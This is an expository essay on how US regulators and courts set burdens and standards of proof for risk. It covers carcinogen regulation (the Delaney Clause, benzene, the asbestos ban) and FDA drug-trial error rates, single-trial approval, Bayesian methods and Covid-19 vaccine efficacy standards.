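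## Cancer-causing chemicals and the asbestos ban

The collider physicists had to rule out a disaster that nobody would survive to record. Chemicals that may cause cancer at low doses could be doing harm all the time, but nobody can tell any cancers they cause from those people would have had anyway. Regulators still have to decide whether to restrict these chemicals as a safety measure. Since 1958, US law has placed the burden of proof sometimes on the companies that sell them and sometimes on the regulators who want to restrict them.

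### Eight billion mice

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published *Science and Trans-Science*, an essay about questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that about 30 rem of X-rays doubles the rate of new mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 0.15 rem (a little over half of what the average person in Britain receives in a year) should raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that confirming this by direct experiment would take 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60% confidence.

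The number is so large because chance variation swamps a small effect. Suppose researchers divide the mice into two equal groups, expose one group to radiation, and expect m mutations in the other. The radiation adds 0.005m mutations. The difference between two such counts varies by chance by about √(2m), and for 95% confidence the added mutations must come to about 1.645 times that:

0.005m = 1.645 × √(2m).

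This gives m ≈ 216,000. Unexposed mice at Oak Ridge had roughly 5 new mutations per 100,000 animals in the genes under study, so each group would need about 4 billion mice. The laboratory's radiation experiments used a little over 2 million, and a Cato Institute history of cancer risk assessment says other experiments are unlikely ever to come close to that size.

A study would need even more people to detect the effect of a chemical that might add a one-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer. About one person in five dies of cancer anyway, so detecting the extra risk by the same method would take nearly 900 billion people in each group. The rule of three gives a far smaller number, 3 million, but it applies only to a harm that has no other cause.

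Regulators therefore extrapolate from animals or workers exposed to high doses, using an assumption about how the risk falls as the dose shrinks. The risk may fall in a straight line to zero, or there may be a dose below which the chemical does no harm. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2001), in *Using a Thought Experiment to Clarify a Radiobiological Controversy*, proposed a mathematical thought experiment that might help settle this question for radiation. While the question remains open, whichever side has to prove the answer is likely to lose.

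### The Delaney Clause and one in a million

Congress added the Delaney Clause to the food laws in 1958. It barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and a similar clause for colourings followed in 1960. These clauses set the acceptable risk at zero, so a manufacturer whose dye gave rats tumours could not keep it on the market by showing that the danger to people was tiny.

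The clause became harder to apply as laboratories improved. Toxicologists tested more chemicals with more sensitive methods and found that some additives in use for years caused tumours. Chemists learned to detect smaller traces, so more substances counted as present in food. In 1977 Congress had to pass a special law to keep saccharin, a popular sweetener, on sale after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the rules prohibited it.

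Under an exception dating from 1962, farmers could give animals a drug that caused cancer, such as the growth promoter DES, if an approved test found no residue in the meat. But a test can only show that any residue is below the smallest amount it can detect. A former chief counsel of the FDA wrote in the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that if the agency insisted on confirming the total absence of residue, the exception "could never be applied". The FDA's solution was to work out how much residue carried a negligible risk and approve any test that could detect that amount.

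To define "negligible", the FDA turned to two cancer researchers. Mantel and Bryan (1961) had defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million, but gave no derivation for the figure. Their method started with animals given a large dose. If none of 100 animals develops a tumour, the 99% upper limit on the tumour rate is 4.5%. Mantel and Bryan assumed that the risk falls slowly from there, by one standard deviation along the bell curve for each tenfold cut in the dose. On that assumption, the risk reaches 1 in 100 million at about 1/8,000 of the dose tested.

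The FDA proposed this limit in July 1973, but its final rule of February 1977 used one in a million, according to the research notes *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*. The change raises the permitted dose about sevenfold on Mantel and Bryan's curve, or a hundredfold if risk is proportional to dose.

The toxicologist Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, later investigated the origin of the one-in-a-million limit, which by then was a common standard for cleaning up hazardous waste. She traced it to a scare over weedkiller in cranberries just before Thanksgiving 1959, after which the government asked cancer researchers what level of a carcinogen was safe. Mantel reportedly told her that he and Bryan "just pulled it out of a hat", and an official at one federal agency told her she shouldn't be asking. Kelly concluded that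 the limit had no scientific or regulatory basis.

The arbitrary origin of the one-in-a-million figure does not make it a bad choice, since no experiment could have supplied the right number. A better criticism is that regulators took a figure devised for traces of hormone in beef and applied it to waste sites, where the costs and benefits are quite different. The figure is also very strict. If all 240 million Americans of the mid-1980s had faced a lifetime risk of one in a million, the result would have been three or four cancers a year. In Britain, HSE's "broadly acceptable" limit is also one in a million, but per year rather than per lifetime, which makes it about 70 times looser.

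The FDA then tried to extend the idea to dyes. In 1985 the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that the agency's commissioner, Frank Young, had claimed discretion to approve ten of them on the grounds that the risk was insignificant. The consumer group Public Citizen sued over two. The FDA put the risk of cancer at one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19, according to the lawyer Cane's summary of the case in *Public Citizen v. Young*. If every American had run those risks, Red No. 19 would have caused about 27 cancers over a lifetime, and Orange No. 17 would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing even one.

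In October 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, with some reluctance, that the clause made no exception for trivial risks. Another of the ten dyes, Red No. 3, remained in food for decades. The FDA revoked its approval in January 2025, citing the Delaney Clause, and gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to stop using it.

The clause sets an acceptable level of risk, but once an animal test is positive, no evidence about the size of the risk can help the producer. The court probably read the law correctly, since Congress had written the rule without exceptions. But treating Orange No. 17 like a potent carcinogen makes little sense as a way of protecting people.

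### The Benzene decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, adopted a policy nearly as strict without explicit instruction from Congress. OSHA presumed that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it applied the policy to benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures, and cut the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. OSHA estimated that the new limit would cost $266 million in investment and then about $34 million a year, and would reduce the exposure of about 35,000 workers.

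The oil industry challenged the limit, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favor by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that OSHA had placed a "concededly impossible burden" on industry, because even industry's witnesses agreed that only zero exposure could protect every worker with certainty. He wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk.

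Stevens gave two numbers to illustrate "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene was. That leaves a million-fold gap between the two figures, and the first is per drink while the second is for regular exposure. Someone who has four drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 100,000 of them, so one in a billion per drink becomes one in 10,000 over a lifetime. The National Academies record that after a court case in 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the person most exposed to an air pollutant, with a goal of 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

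The "more likely than not" standard corresponds to a loss ratio of 1 in the approval rule, meaning that a needless restriction counts as exactly as bad as a failure to protect. The plurality softened this standard by letting OSHA interpret the data using cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them, and by saying that the agency needed nothing close to scientific certainty. OSHA could therefore build caution into its risk estimate instead of the standard of proof.

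Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the evidence the plurality wanted did not exist. Leukaemia can appear from 2 to more than 20 years after exposure to benzene. Two decades earlier, few employers had measured what their workers were breathing, and the limit of 10 parts per million was recent. Marshall wrote that if the plurality wanted OSHA to put a number on the risk, it was asking for the impossible. The agency would either do nothing or "deceive the public" with figures built on arbitrary assumptions, and workers would meanwhile bear the burden of the uncertainty.

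Marshall was right that nobody could measure the risk directly, but the record contained an estimate. An industry witness had calculated that, on the most cautious extrapolation, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life that is 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is within a factor of two of Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low and offered none of its own, because under its policy the size of the risk did not matter. Stevens noted that the agency might have argued that saving two lives every six years was significant, but had never made that finding.

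OSHA was able to meet the burden. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote the plurality needed, said that the agency would not have to quantify a risk when no known method could do so, and the four dissenters agreed on that point. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a numerical risk assessment. If the limit was justified, the failure of the first attempt led to nine years of higher exposure.

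### Ten years' work on asbestos

The evidence against asbestos was much stronger. Workers who breathe its fibres can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. In 1979 the EPA announced that it was considering action under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency proposed several options in 1986. In July 1989 it issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. According to ELR's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a law reporter's summary of the case that followed, the EPA had never before used this part of the Act to ban a dangerous substance. The agency expected the rule to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 after discounting later deaths, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

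Manufacturers sued, and on 18 October 1991 the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Act allowed the EPA to regulate an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that would give adequate protection. The means it listed ranged from outright bans to warning labels and record-keeping. The court held that the EPA should have started with the mildest option, worked out the costs and benefits of each, and moved on to a ban only after showing that no milder option would be adequate.

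The EPA had compared only a complete ban with no further regulation. It had not worked out what intermediate measures would achieve, because it believed that no level of exposure to asbestos was free of risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that the EPA had to decide what level of risk above zero was acceptable and then find the least burdensome way of reaching it. This was a reasonable demand. The EPA's case was weak because, without having set an acceptable level, the agency could not show that stricter workplace rules would fail to reach it.

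Leaving out the intermediate options also exaggerated what the ban would add. Friction products, mainly brakes, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit, or a little over 102 lives after discounting. The manufacturers argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from these products by up to 90%. If exposure fell by 90% and deaths fell in proportion, the controls would save about 92 of the 102 lives, and a ban would save only about 10 more.

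The judges were also troubled by what would replace asbestos. In a study commissioned by the EPA, mechanical engineers warned that substitute brake linings might not be safe in older cars, whose brakes had been designed for asbestos. The agency did not estimate how many people might die in crashes as a result, or assess the cancer risk from substitute materials, although it admitted that some were carcinogens. The judges wrote that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it. They said the EPA had to compare the risks once someone produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, though they did not expect it to test every substitute.

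Banning asbestos pipe would have saved at most about three lives in 13 years, so the ban would have saved no lives overall if substitutes caused that many deaths. The most likely substitute was PVC, whose manufacture involves a known carcinogen, and the judges cited an EPA estimate that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year. This comparison was somewhat unfair to the EPA, because the estimate covered the plants' existing output, while the ban would have added only the harm from making extra PVC to replace asbestos pipe. Still, the EPA had not estimated that extra harm, and had conceded that making the two kinds of pipe might be equally risky for a worker.

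The opinion emphasized the cost per life saved. The last row of the table divides the EPA's total cost by the 202 lives.

| Banned product | Lives saved in 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
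| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| All products | 202 | $450–800 million | $2–4 million |

The average was far lower than the figures for pipe and shingles, so a narrower rule would have kept most of the benefit for much less money. The EPA had also understated the ban's benefits by counting only lives saved before 2000. Asbestos diseases usually take decades to develop, and the judges pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the agency stopped counting. The EPA called the later lives "unquantified benefits" and argued that they justified the high costs. The judges answered that it could not choose so short a period and then rely on the lives it had left out.

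### What happened to the law

The ruling left in place the ban on new uses of asbestos and on products that were already off the market by July 1989. The judges sent the rest of the ban back to the EPA to reconsider, but the agency never reissued it. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the same section until after Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

A burden of proof can be possible to meet in principle and still take so much work that nobody tries. The EPA could have met any single demand on the court's list, such as estimating the effect of warning labels on gaskets or the cancer risk from ductile iron pipe. But it would have had to do this for every product, every milder option and any substitute that an opponent could credibly call dangerous, and then defend each estimate in court. A decade of work had failed even for a substance as notorious as asbestos, so officials had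 little reason to think they would do better with a chemical they knew less about.

The 2016 amendment, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now decides first whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, without considering cost. If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk, and considers cost when choosing how. The amendment also requires the EPA to make a finding about a new chemical's safety before a company can start production. Previously, the company could start if the agency did not object within a set period.

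In March 2024 the EPA used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that the United States still imported. The remaining uses included brake parts, gaskets and filters for making chlorine, and the rule gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert. The ban came 45 years after the EPA first announced that it was looking into asbestos. Opponents challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the first ban. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule, but it withdrew the request the following month.

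### Who should bear the doubt

The best reason for placing the burden on producers is that they know most about their chemicals and profit from selling them, while the people exposed have often not agreed to it. American pesticide law requires manufacturers to establish that their products remain safe. If an answer will take 20 years to emerge, it also seems fairer for a company to go without sales than for workers to be exposed in the meantime. But this argument depends on giving the company a standard it can meet. OSHA's policy did not provide one, and its scope was very wide. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that government scientists had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and that OSHA had tentatively judged 269 of them to be proven.

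Those numbers are also the best argument for requiring the regulator to justify a restriction before imposing it. Powell warned that if OSHA ignored costs, it would spend society's money badly and leave workers less safe overall than if it had tackled the large risks that are cheapest to reduce. The asbestos case illustrates that restrictions can also cause deaths, which a regulator may miss if it never has to justify a ban.

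Courts can also ask less of a regulator without asking nothing. Davis, in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law*, describes an earlier dispute over asbestos, in which OSHA had set a workplace limit of two fibres per millilitre of air but allowed five for the first four years. Trade unions argued that the delay endangered workers. The experts disagreed, and the judges accepted that nobody could predict precisely how much harm the delay would do. They treated the decision as largely one of policy and required OSHA to explain its reasons carefully. This approach avoids paralysis, though it gives an agency more room to be wrong in either direction. (Legal scholars, among them Cass Sunstein and Noah Sachs, still argue about when the burden should shift.)

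A threshold for negligible risks would take many of these disputes out of court. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg proposed basing one on natural radiation. He reasoned that people have always lived with it, so it cannot have been very harmful, and a man-made dose that is small by comparison should be acceptable. His colleague Howard Adler suggested a limit of 20 millirem a year, roughly the amount by which the natural dose varies from place to place. Weinberg admitted that any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but thought that without one, only lawyers would gain from the endless arguments. However, a species can survive even if background radiation gives many of its older members cancer, so human survival doesn't show that natural radiation does little harm.

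Shrader-Frechette criticised the common policy of ignoring any risk of death below one in a million a year. She argued that its defenders wrongly assume that a low probability is enough to make a risk acceptable, and suggested also weighing risks, costs and benefits by ethical criteria. Arithmetic supports part of her case. A risk of one in a million a year, imposed on 240 million people, kills 240 of them annually. If all 2,415 suspected carcinogens exposed everyone to that risk, they would kill about 580,000 Americans a year, more than died of all cancers in the mid-1980s. Nobody is exposed to every chemical at that level, but setting a threshold for each substance does not limit the total risk.

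Baram, in *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law*, complained that American agencies set different limits for the same chemical, which left workers, neighbours and consumers unequally protected. The psychologist Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, thought that a uniform limit would be worse. He argued that people accept a risk as part of a choice that also brings benefits, so a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasted two people whom a limit of one in a million treats alike, a factory worker who chooses to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute, and a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the factory arrived.

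Fischhoff's test is demanding because a proposal fails if even one person loses on balance, though he allowed for compensation. The test is just as demanding for safety measures. Banning asbestos from replacement brakes would have protected the mechanics who fit them, but if the engineers' warning was correct, the ban would have put drivers of older cars at greater risk.

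## New medicines and the Covid-19 vaccines

The EPA tried to ban asbestos without having decided how much risk from it was acceptable. Drug companies in the United States, by contrast, write down what result will count as success before the final trial of a new medicine begins. They usually discuss the plan with the FDA first, and they cannot easily change it once the data arrive.

A 1938 law required companies to submit safety tests for a new drug, but they could start selling it if the government did not object within 60 days. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress decided in 1962 that companies must also provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This put the burden of proof on the company but did not define the standard of proof. *When the Alpha is the Omega* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2017), a history of the FDA's statistical rules, describes how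 little guidance companies had. An FDA official recalled that studies from the 1960s often had no protocol and almost never had a statistical plan. A review of older drugs found hundreds of examples of bad practice, such as researchers selecting a favourable subset of patients after seeing the results.

### Setting the standard before the trial

A modern trial plan names one main outcome, such as survival after two years, and sets a significance level, which is the accepted chance that a drug with no effect will seem to have one. The FDA's usual level is 5%, split equally between results that favour the drug and results that count against it. The chance that a useless drug passes by luck, called the one-sided error rate, is therefore 2.5%.

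The number of patients follows from these choices and two more, the smallest benefit the trial should detect and the acceptable chance of missing it, usually 10% to 20%. Suppose the outcome is a measurement that varies between patients with standard deviation σ, and the benefit to be detected is δ. Each of the two groups then needs

n = 2σ² (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

patients, where z₁ is 1.96 for an error rate of 2.5% and z₂ is 1.28 for a 10% chance of missing a real benefit. If the benefit is an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small, n is about 1,345.

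The FDA holds companies to their trial plans. In 2006 Dendreon applied for approval of Provenge, a treatment for prostate cancer. It had designed its two trials to show that the drug slowed the disease, which required a p-value of at most 0.049. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing.) One trial had a p-value of 0.052. Patients on Provenge had also lived longer, with low p-values, but Dendreon had not made survival the main outcome. The FDA turned the drug down in 2007. Dendreon then ran a larger trial with survival as the main outcome, obtained a p-value of 0.032, and won approval in 2010.

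In hindsight, the first decision looks like a wrongful refusal that made patients wait three years, but the reviewers could not have known that in 2007. If a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass at the 2.5% level. Letting the company choose the outcome afterwards therefore raises the real error rate from 2.5% to about 40%.

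### What an error rate of 2.5% promises

If 1,000 useless drugs go through trials of this kind, about 25 will pass. The share of passing drugs that are useless also depends on how many effective drugs are tested, so it is not necessarily 2.5%, as people often assume.

If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a trial has a 10% chance of missing a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, then 90 of the good drugs pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones. About a fifth of the drugs that pass are therefore useless. If half of the candidates worked, that share would be under 3%. Requiring two successful trials makes a big difference when only 100 of the drugs work. Only about one useless drug in 1,600 passes twice, so probably none or one of the 900 would get through, alongside 81 of the good drugs.

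Even two successful trials can be weak evidence that a drug works if the company has run many trials. *A simulation study of the strength of evidence* examined cases with exactly two significant results and found that the evidence as a whole sometimes favoured the conclusion that the drug had no effect, particularly when there had been many small trials.

The error rate also does not show how much a drug helps. A very large trial can detect a benefit too small for patients to notice, and Kennedy-Shaffer notes that the FDA has generally read the law as requiring evidence of an effect, whatever its size. The error rate is even less informative about rare harms. If 1,345 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still be as high as 1 in 450, by the rule of three.

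### When the two errors have different costs

The same 2.5% applies to drugs for fatal cancers and mild ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what error rate would harm patients least overall. The details below come from an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

In the model, a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and each possibility has a probability of one half. If N people have the disease, approving a useless drug causes a total harm of N × c₁, where c₁ is the harm that side effects do to one patient. Refusing an effective drug causes a total harm of N × c₂, where c₂ is the harm the disease does to one patient. A useless drug also harms the n people who take it during the trial, for a total of n × c₁. If the drug works, each additional participant delays its arrival for everyone else. In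 the model, the harm from this delay is 0.004% of N × c₂ for every patient added to each group.

To measure severity, they took American figures for 2010 and calculated

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

The years are weighted by how disabling the disease is, so severity runs from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, partly because good treatments for prostate cancer already exist. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, and this value is used as c₁ for every drug.

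At the end of the trial, statisticians divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error to get a score, Z. For a useless drug Z averages zero. For an effective one it averages μ, which equals (δ/σ) × √(n/2). The FDA approves the drug if Z reaches a cut-off λ, and for a trial of a given size the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

λ = μ/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/μ.

If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. If refusing a good drug is worse, the cut-off falls and more useless drugs pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo then choose the n that minimizes the total harm. For pancreatic cancer, this gives 1,027 patients in each group and a μ of about 2.83. Since c₂ is about ten times c₁, the cut-off is 0.59, and a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of passing.

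In the table, the loss ratio is c₁ divided by c₂.

| Disease | Severity | Loss ratio | Patients per group | Optimal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
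| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Isakov and colleagues concluded that the FDA's 2.5% threshold is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

The low error rate for prostate cancer is optimal only if the trial also grows to 2,414 patients per group. With the usual 1,345, the same formula gives a rate of 4.2%, which is higher than the FDA's. The analysis therefore supports larger prostate cancer trials, which would make both kinds of error rarer.

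### How far to trust the 28%

For pancreatic cancer, the loss ratio is 0.1, so the approval rule lets the FDA accept a drug that has a 91% chance of being useless. Taking that chance can be rational for a dying patient with nothing else to try, as long as the model's losses and probabilities are about right.

Some of its assumptions are doubtful. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the prior chance of the drug working is 60% instead of 50%, the optimal error rate for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%. A prior chance of one in three lowers it to about 13%. The FDA would therefore be setting its standard of proof largely by guessing how promising a drug was before the trial.

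The result depends even more on the value placed on an effective drug. In the model, the harm of rejecting one equals the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured every patient. Yet the trial is designed to detect a benefit of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c₂ would fall to about the level of c₁, and the optimal error rate would be about 3.6%, close to the figure the FDA already uses. The side-effect estimate could be too low, because many cancer drugs are more toxic than the average treatment, or too high, because it treats every useless drug as toxic when some may not be.

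Critics of the FDA welcomed the analysis anyway. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market think tank FEE, used it to argue that the agency is far too conservative because its incentives are lopsided. Newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug that the FDA approved, but the people who die because it refused a good one are in an "invisible graveyard". This is a good explanation of why an agency might lean towards refusal, but it cannot show by how much, and the size of the correction depends on the analysis's doubtful inputs.

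A uniform standard has practical advantages that the model leaves out. The FDA has to say yes or no, and a fixed cut-off lets a company know in advance what it must achieve. If the cut-off depended on severity, every company would have a reason to argue that its disease was worse than in the official figures and that its drug was unusually promising. A 28% error rate would also make it profitable to test drugs that probably do nothing, since more than a quarter of them would pass, and the quality of candidate drugs would fall. The reviewer of Uniprost, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs that narrowly missed its significance level in two trials, defended the usual error rates as the best balance between keeping useless drugs out and letting good ones in.

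To address the worry about manipulation, Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that patients, doctors, companies and others sit on a board that advises the FDA on how harmful each error is, while the agency alone makes the decisions. That would at least make the loss ratio explicit. By my own calculation, based only on their formula, an ordinary trial with 1,345 patients per group and a 2.5% error rate already implies such a ratio, because it is optimal only for someone who thinks approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as refusing a good one.

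The FDA has never applied exactly the same standard to every disease. Its 1998 guidance allowed other error rates if a company could justify them, and the agency has often accepted one trial instead of two.

### One trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one, along with confirmatory evidence. Kennedy-Shaffer cites a study in which about 37% of new drugs, and more than 80% of new cancer drugs, had reached the market on a single main trial. The FDA often wanted a stronger result when there was only one trial. A drug that doesn't work has a 0.025 chance of passing one trial, so its chance of passing two is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625. Doubling that to count results in both directions gives 0.00125, which some reviewers used as the significance level for a single trial.

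The company Nuvelo agreed to that level for alfimeprase, a drug to dissolve blood clots. The trial's p-value was 0.022, which was low enough for one of a pair of trials but far too high for a single trial, and Nuvelo withdrew its application. Shareholders sued, partly because they thought the company had misled them about which standard applied.

On 18 February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. According to BioPharma Dive, they argued that better technology lets the FDA and companies concentrate on designing one high-quality trial, and that an official change was needed even though many drugs already took this route.

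How much this weakens the standard depends on the error rate the FDA accepts in the single trial. If it accepts a one-sided rate of 2.5% and the confirmatory evidence is worthless, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40. If it requires a two-sided p-value near 0.00125, the chance of a fluke stays about the same. Even then, a second trial protects against problems that a small p-value doesn't rule out, such as a biased design, fraud or an unusual group of patients at one hospital.

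BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that the new policy could extend single-trial approval beyond cancer to fields with less experience of it. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Public Citizen, the group that had sued over the food dyes, objected that Makary and Prasad predicted a "surge in drug development" without citing evidence.

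### Using what is already known

A single trial is more convincing when earlier research already suggests that the drug works. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers express the earlier evidence as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the trial data to obtain the probability that the drug works. People often mistake the p-value for this probability.

In January 2026 the FDA published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, which covers using Bayesian methods to reach a trial's main conclusion. Companies could, for example, borrow data from earlier trials or from other groups of patients. The FDA expects this to help most with rare diseases and with children, where there may never be enough patients for an ordinary trial. For such diseases, requiring the usual evidence can create a burden of proof that cannot be met.

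The first approach in the draft calibrates the Bayesian rule so that a useless drug still has no more than the usual chance of passing. A contributor to a statistics blog, in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), thought this did "not sound encouraging". In a simple trial with one analysis at the end, for example, a favourable prior makes it easier to reach, say, a 97.5% probability that the drug works. But holding the error rate at 2.5% means raising the required probability until the cut-off for Z is back at 1.96, so the earlier evidence makes no difference to the decision.

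Under the draft, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA may in some cases agree to a design without this calibration if the company justifies it with Bayesian measures and tests it against a wide range of scenarios. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) proposes controlling the "false discovery probability" instead. That would address the question patients care about, how likely an apparently successful drug is to be a failure. But the answer would depend on the prior, and a company has an interest in choosing an optimistic one.

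### The standard for a Covid-19 vaccine

In June 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine had entered a final-stage American trial, the FDA published *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). The agency skipped the usual public consultation because of the emergency, and its recommendations were not legally binding. According to Mezher's summary in *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (2020), the main test was that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%.

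Efficacy here means the proportional reduction in cases:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with the vaccine / rate of illness with the placebo).

Suppose a trial with two equal groups records 150 cases, 50 among vaccinated people and 100 among unvaccinated people. The estimated efficacy is 50%, and the 95% confidence interval starts at almost exactly 30%. A trial with fewer cases would therefore need a higher estimate to pass, and a larger trial with an estimate of 45% would fail however precise that estimate was.

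Heidt reported in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that experts disagreed over whether a 50% minimum was too low or too demanding. Both views are reasonable. If no better vaccine had existed, refusing one that prevented 45% of cases would have left people unprotected. But a weak vaccine might have made people careless and drawn volunteers away from trials of better ones. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* noted that a numerical minimum seemed to set a precedent for product approvals. The FDA later dropped the minimum and asked companies to justify their own figures.

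The guidance was much less exact about harm. *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better, FDA says* (Fox, 2020) reported that new vaccines should be at least as safe as other vaccines against infectious diseases, with three to four weeks of follow-up. In October 2020 the FDA began requiring that at least half of the participants in the main trial be followed for two months after their last dose before it would authorise emergency use. Most serious reactions to past vaccines had occurred within about six weeks. The change made authorisation before the November election practically impossible, and the White House resisted it.

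The first three vaccines authorised in the United States easily passed the efficacy test, according to the trial reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Vaccine | Cases with vaccine | Cases with placebo | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 8 | 162 | 95.0% | 90.3–97.6% |
| Moderna | 11 | 185 | 94.1% | 89.3–96.8% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 116 | 348 | 66.9% | 59.0–73.4% |

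The Johnson & Johnson figure is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only moderate to severe illness, from two weeks after a single dose, and because many participants lived in countries where new variants were spreading.

Pfizer's trial also shows that Bayesian methods can work within the traditional limits on error. Its plan defined success at the final analysis as a probability above 98.6% that efficacy exceeded 30%, and the statisticians chose 98.6% to hold the overall error rate at 2.5%. The results were so strong that any sensible rule would have led to the same conclusion.

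### A harm of a few per million

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed rare blood clots and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and one of the women had died. Americans had by then received about 6.8 million doses.

The main trial had given the vaccine to about 21,900 people. If none of them had developed the condition, the upper limit on its rate, by the rule of three, would have been about 137 per million. Later reports suggested that the true rate was a little over 3 per million. At that rate, a trial would need to vaccinate nearly a million people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Longer follow-up would not have helped, because symptoms usually began within about two weeks.

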